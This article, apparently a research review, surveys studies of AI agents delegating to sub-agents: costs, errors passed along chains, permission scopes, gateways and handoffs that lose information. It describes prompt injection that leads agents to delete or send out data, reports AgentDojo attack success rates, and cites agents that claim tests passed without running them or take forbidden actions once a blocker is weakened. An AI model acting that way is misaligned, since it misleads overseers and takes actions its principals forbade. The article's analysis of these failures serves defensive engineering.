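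Eight models did the tasks alone and then again as main agents that could start specialised sub-agents for jobs like reading papers or writing Office documents. In the table below, the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 tasks on which a model used sub-agents anyway. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 tasks on which it used none. The last column covers only successful runs on tasks where the model delegated.

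| Model | Over-delegation | Under-delegation | Change in success rate, all tasks (points) | Cost as a multiple of working alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | +10.2 | 0.96 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | +10.2 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | +4.2 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.0% | 79.7% | +3.6 | 1.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 50.6% | 26.9% | +1.2 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 0.0 | 2.0 |
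| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.8% | 39.3% | −4.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 93.5% | 7.8% | −21.7 | 2.6 |

GPT-5.6-Sol delegated on 72 of the 77 tasks that didn't need it. With sub-agents available, it solved 9 tasks that it had failed alone but failed 45 that it had solved alone, and its cost rose by $4.20 per task. On a course enrolment task, it ran four sub-agents one after another and took 63 steps, compared with 25 alone. On the same task, GLM-5.3 ran its sub-agents in parallel and cut the critical steps (the length of the longest chain of work) from 36 to 23.

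Kimi-K3's results are better evidence for restraint than for delegation, although they look more favorable to delegation than any others in the table. With sub-agents available, its success rate rose and its cost fell by $0.40 per task, but it delegated on only 57 of the 166 tasks. Ding and colleagues counted 130 cases in which it did better with sub-agents available, meaning that it completed a task it had otherwise failed, or finished one at lower cost or in fewer steps. It didn't start any sub-agents in 89 of those cases.

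When a model improves in runs where it could delegate but doesn't, the main agent's instructions may have helped, because they were longer in that set-up and included advice about checking requirements. Chance is another likely reason, since the totals are consistent with a single pair of runs for each task and model, and agents often take a different route when they repeat a task. Across all eight models, runs without delegation account for 305 of the 625 better cases and 254 of the 703 worse ones, so a lot of the variation in MS-Eval has nothing to do with sub-agents.

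### What near-ideal delegation costs

Perhaps delegation only looks expensive because models do it badly. To test this, Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash their own delegation plans, which it followed closely. They report cost as an index, the single agent's cost divided by the sum of both costs, so 50% means that the two cost the same. With the plans, the index was 23.6%. If *S* is the cost of working alone and *D* the cost with delegation,

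*S* / (*S* + *D*) = 0.236, so *D* / *S* = (1 − 0.236) / 0.236 ≈ 3.2

Near-ideal delegation therefore cost about 3.2 times as much as a single agent. The success rate was about the same, and the matching index for speed (53.5%) implies about 13% fewer critical steps. That is a large extra cost for a modest gain in speed, although the figures cover one cheap model and only the delegated tasks it completed.

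When the same model made its own choices, delegation cost about twice as much as working alone. The plans were probably more expensive because they were designed to run as much work in parallel as possible. They were ideal for speed and for keeping the context clear, but nobody optimised them for cost. On tasks that only needed sub-agents to gather information, the plans included an average of 8.6 sub-agents.

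Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, which fits the ratio of nearly four that Anthropic found for Research. The systems use the extra tokens to repeat context for each agent, exchange messages and summarise results. In one of Anthropic's experiments, with separate agents to plan, write, test and review software, the sub-agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

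### Failures that pass down the chain

In 124 MS-Eval cases, a model succeeded alone but failed when it could delegate. Ding and colleagues attribute over half of these failures to failed, corrupted or unverified outputs passing from one agent to the next. For GPT-5.6-Sol, they attribute 33 of 45 failures to this cause.

One of these tasks was about teaching assistants' workloads. A sub-agent worked for a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary data. Other sub-agents then used the summary to create a spreadsheet, a Notion page and emails. With sub-agents, GPT-5.6-Sol failed the task after 41 critical steps, although it had solved the same task alone in 21.

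The instructions may have made this worse. They told the main agent to trust any sub-agent output that met the agreed format and requirements, so it had a reason not to check further. A stricter prompt might have prevented some of the failures, but it would have required more checking.

### How far to trust these results

Comparisons between the models in MS-Eval are shaky. The harness is a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi-Code, which may have given Kimi-K3 an advantage, and Kimi-K3 ran at maximum reasoning effort while GPT-5.6-Sol ran at medium. This matters less for comparing a model with itself, because the setting was the same with and without sub-agents. GPT-5.6-Sol's loss of 21.7 points is too large to dismiss as chance, though OpenAI has since released newer models that may delegate better.

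Annotators used their judgement to label when delegation was needed, and they may have applied that label too readily. Kimi-K3 did not delegate in half of the cases labelled as needing it, yet it still tied for the largest improvement. If the labels are too generous, the over-delegation rate could understate the problem. The wording of some tasks may also have encouraged delegation. One sample task is explicitly described as a multi-agent task, with a designated sub-agent to write each file.

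### Six multi-agent designs against one agent

In a broader comparison, *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt six published multi-agent designs in one framework and tested them against a single agent with the same model (GPT-4.1), tools and scoring. Each design ran three times on 3,302 problems from ten benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding, reading and following instructions.

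The single agent averaged 76.65%. Five of the six designs did worse in every run, by 1.71 to 8.76 points on average. Only EvoAgent, which generates and revises the instructions for its agents, did better. It scored 79.70% using 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent, and nearly two-thirds of its net gain came from one set of reasoning puzzles. ChatEval, in which agents discuss an answer, used 4.34 times as many tokens as the single agent but scored lower.

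Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run. Discussion changed the answer from right to wrong 36 times and from wrong to right only 6 times.

This doesn't settle the argument about sub-agents, because most of these designs have agents debate or play roles. Jarvis is closer to ordinary delegation, with a controller that plans the job and assigns the parts. It trailed the single agent by about 7 points on the ten benchmarks, while using roughly a third of the tokens. The problems were also mostly short, so context rot had little time to develop.

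On GAIA, a set of 165 longer questions that involve searching and reading files, Jarvis scored 46.67% and the single agent 37.58%, and Jarvis again used fewer tokens. Claude Code running GPT-4.1 with sub-agents reached 66.67%, but it had different software and limits, so the sub-agents may not explain the higher score. With another model, Qwen3-32B, all six designs did worse than the single agent. Each of these results comes from one run. The single agent could also call a search helper, so the baseline included some delegation.

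### When splitting the work pays

Delegation does help with some tasks. MS-Eval includes 130 cases in which a model failed alone but succeeded with sub-agents available, slightly more than the 124 in which it succeeded alone but failed with sub-agents available. Many of the 130 successes involved no delegation, but Ding and colleagues credit 41 of them to parallel work. On one task, Kimi-K3 reached its 100-step limit when working alone but finished in 67 critical steps when sub-agents read the course pages in parallel. Each sub-agent had its own 100-step limit, so delegating also gave the model more steps. In another 148 cases, moving bulky work into a separate context made a successful run cheaper or shorter.

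*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models a job as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and weighs context rot in a single agent against what a fresh agent loses at the handoff. In this model, splitting the job is better once the errors it avoids outweigh the handoff losses.

Their illustration is an agent checking a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400, and a summary for a fresh agent takes 300. With a context of *c* tokens, the loss at a step is

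*g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*

For small values, *g* is close to the probability of failure. A single agent's loss at step *t* is 0.007 + 0.002*t*. If a fresh agent takes over at every step, each one starts with a short context and has a loss of 0.0105, plus 0.02 for the handoff, or 0.0305 in total. The single agent becomes less reliable than a fresh one at step 12, even counting the handoff. Its total loss for the whole job overtakes the split system's at step 22, so it's better not to split a job with fewer than 22 steps.

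Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration. They then measured the two effects on a real ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, and predicted that agents working five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at a depth of 10 steps. The split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they didn't test depths below 20. A ledger probably also suits handoffs unusually well, because the next agent can continue from a short note, whereas building Flappy Bird involves many more unstated decisions that have to be passed on.

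Anthropic advises dividing work by the context it needs. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because it already has the reasons for the design in its context. Research on Asian and European markets can go to separate agents, since each can start without the other's findings. Anthropic finds that several agents consistently outperform one when a job needs a cleaner context, parallel work or specialised agents. In other situations, it says, the drawbacks of coordination usually outweigh the benefits. It has seen teams spend months building multi-agent systems, only to find that better prompts for a single agent worked equally well.

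### Cognition's revised position

In *Multi-Agents*, published ten months after the original essay, Yan (2026) still thinks that groups of agents writing in parallel rarely work well, but now recommends letting other agents contribute ideas and criticism while one agent makes the changes.

Cognition does this with Devin Review, an agent that checks Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Contrary to the earlier advice to share everything, it works best when it starts without any of Devin's context. Yan explains that such a reviewer avoids context rot and will question instructions that Devin accepted. Devin then uses its fuller context to decide which findings matter.

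Sharing the full context still works better when an agent needs advice. In another experiment, a cheaper model, SWE-1.5, could consult a stronger one about difficult problems, and Cognition found it best to send the stronger model a full copy of the context. But SWE-1.5 wasn't good at recognising when it needed help or knowing what to ask. Pairing two strong models worked much better.

Cognition has also partly adopted the kind of delegation that Yan once warned against. A manager Devin can now split a large job among several child Devins and combine their results. Yan reports no comparison with a single agent. Making the system coherent took more work than expected, Yan says. The managers gave overly detailed instructions when they had little context on the code, and gave instructions as if the child agents had information that only the managers had. By default, the child agents didn't pass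 on discoveries that the others needed.

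## The case for limits enforced by software

Writing better briefs and delegating less both depend on the main agent's judgement. The agent has to notice what a brief leaves out, or that a task isn't worth handing over, which GPT-5.6-Sol rarely did in MS-Eval. Some engineers therefore want ordinary software to decide what a sub-agent may access or change, whether it may delegate further, and when its work counts as finished.

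Supporters of software-enforced limits argue that a limit written in a prompt is only a request. A model told to "always ask before deleting" will usually ask, but it may not after reading a web page that contains planted instructions to delete something (an attack called prompt injection). Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that an approval step in a prompt isn't equivalent to one in a gateway that every tool call has to pass through. The gateway blocks a forbidden deletion regardless of why the agent attempted it. Delegation strengthens the argument, because a written rule has to be passed on at every handoff. If the main agent leaves "don't edit any files" out of the brief, the sub-agent never sees the rule.

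### Rules that developers train into models

Developers can train a model to follow a rule instead of relying on a prompt alone. OpenAI publishes its intended rules in the Model Spec, and the version of 29 October 2026 covers delegation. thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares that version with the previous one, reports a new note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. A main agent that isn't allowed to edit a file therefore shouldn't have a sub-agent edit it. The new version also makes controlling and communicating side effects a user-level principle, which a user can explicitly override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this principle now has clearer guidance on authorisation.

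An earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ranks sources of instructions by authority and puts tool outputs at the bottom, with none. The model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking source gives them authority. According to thezvi, the ranking is fundamentally unchanged in the new version. In a system like SearchSwarm, where a sub-agent's report reaches the main agent as the result of a tool call, a line in the report saying "now delete the old library" would therefore not count as an order. But the rule would not stop the main agent from believing a false statement in the report that nothing uses the library.

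OpenAI wants its models to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions to act well in these situations. People who favour software limits would reply that the model is still the one applying the rule, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

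### Permissions that can only narrow

The simplest limit to enforce is on what a sub-agent can reach. Muruaga gives each agent a scope with four parts:

*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

*R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, and *D* the classes of data it may handle. *X* lists pairs of actions that may not both occur in one session. An agent might be allowed to read confidential files and to send external email, for example, but not to do both. When agent *i* − 1 starts agent *i*, the infrastructure calculates the new agent's scope from its parent's scope and the scope defined for its role:

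*S*(*i*) = (*R*(*i* − 1) ∩ *R*_role, *A*(*i* − 1) ∩ *A*_role, *D*(*i* − 1) ∩ *D*_role, *X*(*i* − 1) ∪ *X*_role)

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition that appears in either. Suppose the main agent in the payments example may read and edit both repositories, and it starts a searcher whose role allows only reading. If the searcher then starts a helper whose role allows reading and editing, the helper can still only read, because the searcher's scope doesn't include editing and no brief can restore it.

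Muruaga also limits the damage an agent can do. Each resource *r* gets a rating, blast(*r*), between 0 and 1, and each agent has a ceiling on the total. The resources still within its reach are

*BR*(*i*) = *R*(*i*) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ ceiling(*i*) − used(*i*)}

At each step down the chain, the ceiling can't rise and the amount already used can't fall, so the remaining allowance never grows. *R* never grows either. Therefore *BR*(*i*) ⊆ *BR*(*i* − 1), meaning that a sub-agent can never reach more than its parent could. It may be able to reach just as much, because the proof doesn't require the set to shrink. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, calls for a stricter limit, under which a delegating agent passes on only the resources that the subtask needs.

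A rule about each chain doesn't limit what several sub-agents can use in total. A parent with 10 units of budget left could start five sub-agents and give each 10. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) rules this out by requiring that the budgets of sub-agents running at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left.

Software also needs a way to tell which of two scopes is narrower, which is easy for lists of repositories but much harder for descriptions of work. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), another proposal for authorising agents, finds it easier to restrict what agents can access than to constrain everything they might do. It leaves the ordering of scopes to each domain.

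Narrow permissions can also build the original mistake into the software. If the searcher's role covers only the website's repository, the searcher can't read the mobile app's code, even if it identifies that code as relevant. It would then return the same false answer, and the harness would log no violation.

### What the gateway stopped and what it cost

Muruaga tested the narrowing rules on 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs, and all 99 came out as intended. This shows that the program implements its own rules, but not how often real sub-agents would break them.

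The larger tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and messaging tasks while exposed to planted text meant to hijack it. Muruaga assumed the hijack had succeeded and inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the area | 0% |
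| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway couldn't distinguish most of the attacks that got through from the user's own task. If the task involves creating a calendar entry, for example, it can't tell a malicious entry from a proper one. The gateway also depends on someone writing a complete list of forbidden pairs. On InjecAgent, another set of attacks, the full list stopped every attempt to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing.

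The protection reduced the share of ordinary user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed on AgentDojo. The share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. The loss varied a lot between areas. With approvals, the completion rate hardly changed for travel tasks but fell by 13 points for messaging tasks.

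These tests involved attackers rather than overeager sub-agents, but the gateway would block a forbidden action from either. The results should therefore apply to sub-agent actions that are clearly outside a task. They apply less well to bad decisions within it. Muruaga explicitly does not address whether a permitted action is the right one, and 60.4% of InjecAgent's direct-harm attacks still succeeded because each needed only one permitted action.

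### A guard against endless delegation

A sub-agent that can start other sub-agents could pass its whole task to one of them, which could do the same, and so on without any of them doing the work. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a guard against this in Lossless Context Management, which manages context and delegation for their coding agent Volt. To delegate further, a sub-agent must state what it is handing over and what it will still do itself. If it keeps nothing, the harness rejects the request and returns an instruction to do the work directly.

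A chain of delegation must end if tasks are made of whole pieces and each sub-agent delegates strictly less than it received. If the first sub-agent receives *n* pieces, it must keep at least one, so the next gets at most *n* − 1, and so on. The chain therefore contains at most *n* sub-agents. For example, in a search of three repositories, the first sub-agent keeps one and delegates two, and the second keeps one and delegates one. The third must search its single repository itself because it has nothing smaller to delegate.

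The argument needs a smallest piece. A quantity that halves at every step gets smaller forever without reaching zero.

It also needs the stated scopes to be accurate, and a sub-agent can break this without meaning to. Suppose its task is to find every use of the old library. It hands over "locate all references to the old library" and keeps "summarise the findings". Both fields look sensible, but the search it hands over is as big as the one it received, and the summarising is new work created by delegating. The next sub-agent can do the same, so the chain could continue forever. To prevent this, the work a sub-agent keeps must be part of the task it received, so that the task it hands over is smaller. A program can check this if the scopes are lists of files or repositories. If they are sentences, the limit again depends on a model judging whether one task is smaller than another.

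Ehrlich and Blackman exempt the main agent, read-only explorers that can't start sub-agents, and tasks split into parallel parts. They reason that parallel parts don't form a chain. But Volt also lets a parallel worker split its own part again, which creates further levels. They report no runaway cases, probably, they think, because each level works on something smaller, such as a repository and then its files.

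They saw no excessive delegation in their evaluation either, and conclude that the system needs no fixed limit on depth. That conclusion seems a bit premature. The evaluation used a benchmark for reasoning over long texts, and the absence of endless chains is good evidence for the guard only if such chains would otherwise have appeared. Even a chain that must end can be far too long, since a task with 1,000 files could pass through 1,000 sub-agents. A fixed depth limit like Claude Code's is cruder, because it can also stop useful delegation, but it works whatever the sub-agents declare. A developer can use both.

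### Deciding in advance how to check the result

Permissions and depth limits don't help when a sub-agent's report is false. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition" to address this. Before delegating a task, the system must have a way to verify the outcome. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the system splits the task, and splits the parts further if the same is true of them. It delegates only once every part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

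The payments brief, "Check whether anything still uses the old one", fails at the start, because no program can confirm "nothing uses it" as it stands. Splitting it might give something like this:

| Part of the task | How the harness could check it |
| --- | --- |
| List all the company's repositories | Compare the list with the records of the company's code-hosting service |
| Search each repository for the library | Confirm that a search ran in each one and finished without an error |
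| Replace any remaining uses | Remove the library from a test copy, then build every product and run its tests |
| Find rarely used scripts that load the library indirectly | No reliable automatic check |

Before the company retired the library, the test build would have shown that the mobile app still depended on it. The build would have included the app even though the main agent left it out of the brief, because the list of repositories comes from the company's records. But if an outside contractor kept the app's code somewhere else, every check would pass and the app would still break. Writing the contract first moves the unstated assumption into the contract, where it is easier to find but can still go unnoticed.

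The table also shows that some parts need no sub-agent, such as getting the list of repositories if the harness can do that itself. Delegating under a contract is most useful when checking the result takes much less work than producing it, as with replacing the remaining uses.

Volt has a tool that could handle the search more safely than a single sub-agent. It starts a sub-agent for each item in a list and records whether each one is pending, running, completed or failed. If the harness supplied the full list of repositories, the tool would record a crashed sub-agent as failed, so the crash couldn't be mistaken for an empty result.

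Tomašev and colleagues present a framework without experiments, but *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes a working example of a similar idea for a simulated robot. Ordinary software calculates what the controller must do from the requirement for the whole robot and the known behaviour of its fixed parts. It then builds the language model's work order and the test from the same formulas, so the model can't be given one task and graded on another. When a run fails, the software traces the first violation to a particular formula and the component responsible for it. This method requires somebody to express the requirements as formulas, which few people could do for a task like "find out whether we still need this library".

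### Finished is not the same as correct

Many harnesses already decide when a sub-agent has finished, which is easy to mistake for checking its work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes between software that confirms an agent followed the protocol and software that confirms the result is correct. Its example is a harness that accepts a task as complete, without examining the work itself, when the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no subtasks remain open, and the agent has confirmed at least twice that it is done.

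In another of their examples, a program accepts code if the agent's report contains the text "tests: pass", but the agent may have written that without running the tests. A harness has to run the tests itself to verify that they pass. Requiring a fixed report format doesn't solve this problem, because a false claim can follow the format too. MS-Eval's instructions about trusting sub-agents came close to the same mistake.

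Running a test verifies only what the test covers, which is how ChatDev's faulty chess program passed review. Romanchuk and Bondar argue more generally that the automated checks companies run on new code can confirm that the existing tests pass, but not that those tests are sufficient or that the code does what anyone wanted.

They also think that more automated checks can make human review worse. Agents can increase the number of changes that need approval each day almost without limit, while the number a reviewer can properly understand stays roughly fixed. Once there are far more changes than the reviewer can understand, the reviewer approves whatever has passed the automated checks, and each extra check is another reason not to read the code. This argument is plausible, but it rests on assumptions and schematic examples, with no measurements. Extra checks also catch errors that a hurried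 reviewer would have missed, so their overall effect could be positive or negative.

### Tasks that no program can check

The biggest difficulty for this view is that machines cannot verify the outcomes of many useful tasks. Tomašev and colleagues say that open-ended research is hard to verify and needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. For a subjective task, such as designing a compelling logo, they expect a person to say what counts as good. When the parties disagree about a result, their framework sends the dispute to a panel of human experts or AI agents, so the software only ensures that the panel judges the result.

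Splitting a task further can replace it with a different one. Suppose the main agent wants to know which of two designs for the new payments system will be easier to maintain. A sub-agent could count the files in each design, list the dependencies and measure how much of the code has tests. A program could verify all three results, but none of them would show which design is easier to maintain, and someone who knows both designs well might reasonably prefer the one with more files.

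Splitting a task also creates places where the parts have to fit together. In Yan's Flappy Bird example, a program could confirm that the background loads and that the bird moves when the player taps, and the game would still look wrong. The patches in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* had the same problem in ordinary code. With *k* parts, *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs might conflict, or 3 pairs for three parts and 45 for ten. Most pairs probably don't interact, but checking each part separately won't find the ones that do. The robot example avoids this by deriving the controller's contract from the requirement for the whole robot, but it covers only the conflicts that the formulas describe.

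Tomašev and colleagues accept that a simple, low-risk task may not be worth the overhead of negotiating, writing a contract and verifying the result, and that an agent should then just do it. A task that is hard to check as a whole might therefore have to be split into pieces so small that none is worth delegating. It would then be better to keep the whole task in the main agent, which is roughly what Yan recommended for different reasons.

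Software can still limit the damage from a wrong answer by controlling the action that follows. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter handling of anything irreversible, and Muruaga's gateway gives each action an impact score based on how hard it is to undo, how much damage it could do and how sensitive the data is. An action that scores above a threshold needs a single-use approval tied to that exact action. In the payments example, the harness could refuse to retire the old library until every product had built without it, whatever the sub-agent reported. For the question about maintainable designs, the harness could give the sub-agent read-only access and confirm that the files it cites exist, but the main agent would still have to judge the answer.

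## What sub-agents are not told, and what they wrongly inherit

Software that blocks forbidden actions can't supply a fact the main agent left out of the brief. In the payments example, a full copy of the main agent's context would have included the user's remark about the mobile app, and the sub-agent would probably have searched the right places. Yan argues for sharing full traces because of omissions like this one.

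A full copy also contains the main agent's mistakes. Suppose the main agent noted early on that only the website used the old library, and the user later corrected it. The copy would contain both the wrong note and the correction, and the sub-agent would have to work out which was correct. More context can therefore remove one hidden assumption and pass on another. Several 2026 studies measured these effects, mostly one at a time and often with small models.

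### A missing field name

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses. The model interviews a simulated business user, writes an agent and submits it for testing on new data. In the researchers' own harness, AppSciAgent, a main agent interviews the user and hands the programming to a coding sub-agent. Each call to the sub-agent starts a new conversation, although files from earlier calls stay in the workspace. The main agent can brief it only through two free-text fields, `task` and `context`.

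On some tasks, the finished agent has to read an attached file, such as a contract to review. The main agent's instructions state that the file's contents arrive base64-encoded in a field named `file_data`. In one build, the main agent, Claude Opus 4.8, told the coding sub-agent that the input might include files and that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent wrote code that looked for fields named `content`, `data` and `b64`. These guesses were reasonable but wrong, so the finished agent never saw the contract, and it scored 0.37. In another build of the same task, the main agent told the sub-agent to decode the "file data", and the finished agent scored 0.50.

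Srivastava and colleagues then audited 292 builds by seven models. On the three tasks with attachments, they checked whether the code mentioned `file_data`. On the three tasks that require particular fields in the answer, they checked whether the finished agent's answers followed the required format. They chose field names because a program can search for them, while it is much harder to tell whether a business rule was passed on.

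The audit found 54 failures. In 29 of them, the main agent had the field name but didn't pass it on. In another 19, the main agent had never obtained the required names from the user, and in the remaining 6 the sub-agent had the names and still made a mistake. The 29 losses look very different depending on the comparison:

| Compared with | Share lost in the handoff |
| --- | --- |
| All failures over field names | 29 of 54 (54%) |
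| All builds on tasks with attachments | 29 of 126 (23%) |
| All builds | 29 of 292 (10%) |

So the handoff caused about half of the failures of this kind, and much less than half of all failures. Its true share may be a little higher, because when a name arrived after the sub-agent had written the code, the audit counted that as the sub-agent's error.

Of the 29 losses, 24 occurred on the contract review task and only one on a task about customer calls. The specification for customer calls mentions `file_data`, while the one for contract review has no section on the input format. A detail seems more likely to reach the sub-agent if it is in the task description than if it is only in the main agent's general instructions.

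On contract review, builds that lost the name averaged 0.18, and the others averaged 0.44. Differences between the models probably explain some of that gap, since weaker ones lost the name more often. GPT-OSS-120B lost it in 8 of its 18 builds with attachments, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4 of 18, and Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost it.

Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also did the same tasks in their developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, where the agent that reads the specification also writes the code. None of the three models failed to read attachments in any of its 18 builds. This is good evidence that the handoff caused the losses, but those harnesses also provided the specification as a file. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their coding sub-agent the same file, which should fix the problem while still letting them delegate the coding.

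The field names also explain only part of the difference between the harnesses. Opus 5 never lost the name, yet it scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in AppSciAgent when both included a step for improving the finished agent. Without that step, it scored higher in AppSciAgent (55.7%) than in Claude Code (51.7%).

### Findings that don't reach the main agent

Reports can lose important details too. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested agents on 100 variants of the checks a bank makes on its customers. In one task, a company has a hidden owner whom the bank must screen. In another, a customer has the same name as someone on a watch list, but a different date of birth and nationality, so the bank shouldn't escalate the case. One agent finds the decisive fact, which has to reach the agent that decides.

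When a main agent delegated to sub-agents, Qwen2.5-32B agents lost 22 of the 26 decisive facts they had found and needed to pass on. In a fixed chain of three agents, they lost 9 of 16. The single agent lost none by definition, because the measure counts only facts lost in a handoff.

The losses led to errors in both directions. The main agent failed to order a check because it lacked the fact about the hidden owner, and it escalated a case it should have approved because it lacked the mismatched date of birth. Telling it to be more cautious would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

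Delegation did help Qwen find the facts. Its sub-agents found them in 27 of 100 runs, compared with 16 for the single agent, possibly because the main agent's assignments led to more targeted questions. A stronger model, gpt-4.1-mini, lost only 1 of 18 facts when working through sub-agents. But neither model could really do the task. Only 8 of 596 runs met all the requirements, so the experiment is better evidence of how facts get lost than of how well a capable system would perform.

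When a sub-agent leaves a detail out of its report, the main agent can also leave it out of the next brief. In *Lost in Delegation*, a main agent told a sub-agent to get growth figures from the World Bank's website, which refused access. The sub-agent didn't report this, so the main agent kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Across the study, when a page had refused access, single agents answered about 73% of questions correctly, compared with 54% for systems that had to delegate every question.

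### When a requirement becomes a caveat

A handoff can mention a requirement without making clear that it is mandatory. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline, but the security review hasn't approved it. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

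The missing approval is a blocker, an unmet requirement that forbids an action until someone resolves it. Sun and colleagues record each blocker in four parts:

| Part | In the vendor example |
| --- | --- |
| Stop status | Don't send the summary yet |
| Unmet prerequisite | Approval from the security review |
| Who can resolve it | The people responsible for the security review |
| Permitted fallback | Request approval |

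In each run of their experiment, a reviewer with access to the full policy identifies the blocker, and a model then writes a handoff. An executor, which sees the handoff and the goal but not the policy, then chooses from a fixed list of actions. The main experiment contains 1,296 of these runs, or episodes, across six model configurations. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every one.

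Sun and colleagues measured deactivated blockers and forbidden actions. A blocker counts as deactivated if the handoff no longer presents it as a reason to stop, either because necessary parts are missing or because the wording has turned it into a caveat. An action counts as forbidden if the original policy prohibits it, regardless of what the handoff contains.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
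| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed it on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral: left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Multihop compression: shortened it over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that kept the structure of the record | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeatedly described the action as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |

Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral did but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The two results can differ because deactivation is judged from the handoff's text, while forbidden actions are counted from what one executor did after reading it. A handoff can lose enough of the record to count as damaged and still give the executor a reason not to act.

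It also matters that the executor was told to use a permitted fallback if the handoff contained an explicit blocker, but not to let caveats stop it. Ownership deferral turns a named person's duty into an optional check for the next agent, which the executor could read as permission to continue. Multihop compression mostly deletes information. It removed the stop status in 86% of cases but the fallback in only 54%, so many executors still had a safe action available. This probably explains part of the difference between the two rows, although they also come from different sets of episodes (120 for ownership deferral and 72 for compression).

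### Restoring the blocker

Sun and colleagues then took 64 unrepaired handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and put the missing information back. They ran each version through two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per row:

| Parts restored | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
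| All except the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All except who can resolve it | 92.2% | 0% |
| All except the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status had the largest effect. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, adding it alone reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite reduced it to 73.4%. Executors apparently don't treat "approval is missing" as an instruction to wait, so a brief should state which action is off limits and until when. The other parts are still useful, because an agent told only to stop may have no way to tell whom to ask or what it can do in the meantime.

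Besides changing the description of the blocker, the repair updated the handoff's status fields and, whenever it restored the fallback, replaced the recommended action with a safe one. Some executors may simply have followed the new recommendation.

Changing the executor's instructions worked almost as well. When the researchers told it to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged. This may be enough for a single action, but a later agent that receives the same handoff without that instruction could make the original mistake. A test of only the final action would also not detect the damage.

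The percentages don't show how often agents weaken blockers in ordinary work, because the tasks were synthetic and the researchers designed many of the handoff conditions to put pressure on the blocker. Results also varied widely between models. With thinking off, DeepSeek's V4-Pro deactivated 70.4% of blockers across all conditions. In a smaller set of runs, also with thinking off, GPT-5.4 deactivated 2.9% and took no forbidden actions.

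### Copying requirements word for word

If paraphrasing causes the damage, software could pass on the user's original wording instead. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a main agent copy each of the user's requirements word for word and pair it with a condition that a program can check. The harness confirms that the quotation appears in the user's request, then adds a digital signature so that later agents can't alter the list unnoticed. Before the system acts, the harness checks the final decision against every item.

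In tests with Qwen3-8B and deliberate attacks on the requirements, this reduced the share of runs ending in a violation from 69.4% to 9.0%. The remaining violations disappeared when the researchers replaced the main agent's list with a perfect one, so those errors had entered before the signature, when the main agent wrote down the wrong requirement or missed one.

Without an attacker, the signed lists led to slightly more violations than an ordinary structured handoff on two other models (11.1% against 2.8% with gpt-oss-20b, and 16.7% against 8.3% with gemma-4-12b). The researchers didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. In the payments example, a signed list would preserve the user's remark about the mobile app only if the main agent had recognised it as a requirement, whereas a full copy would include it either way.

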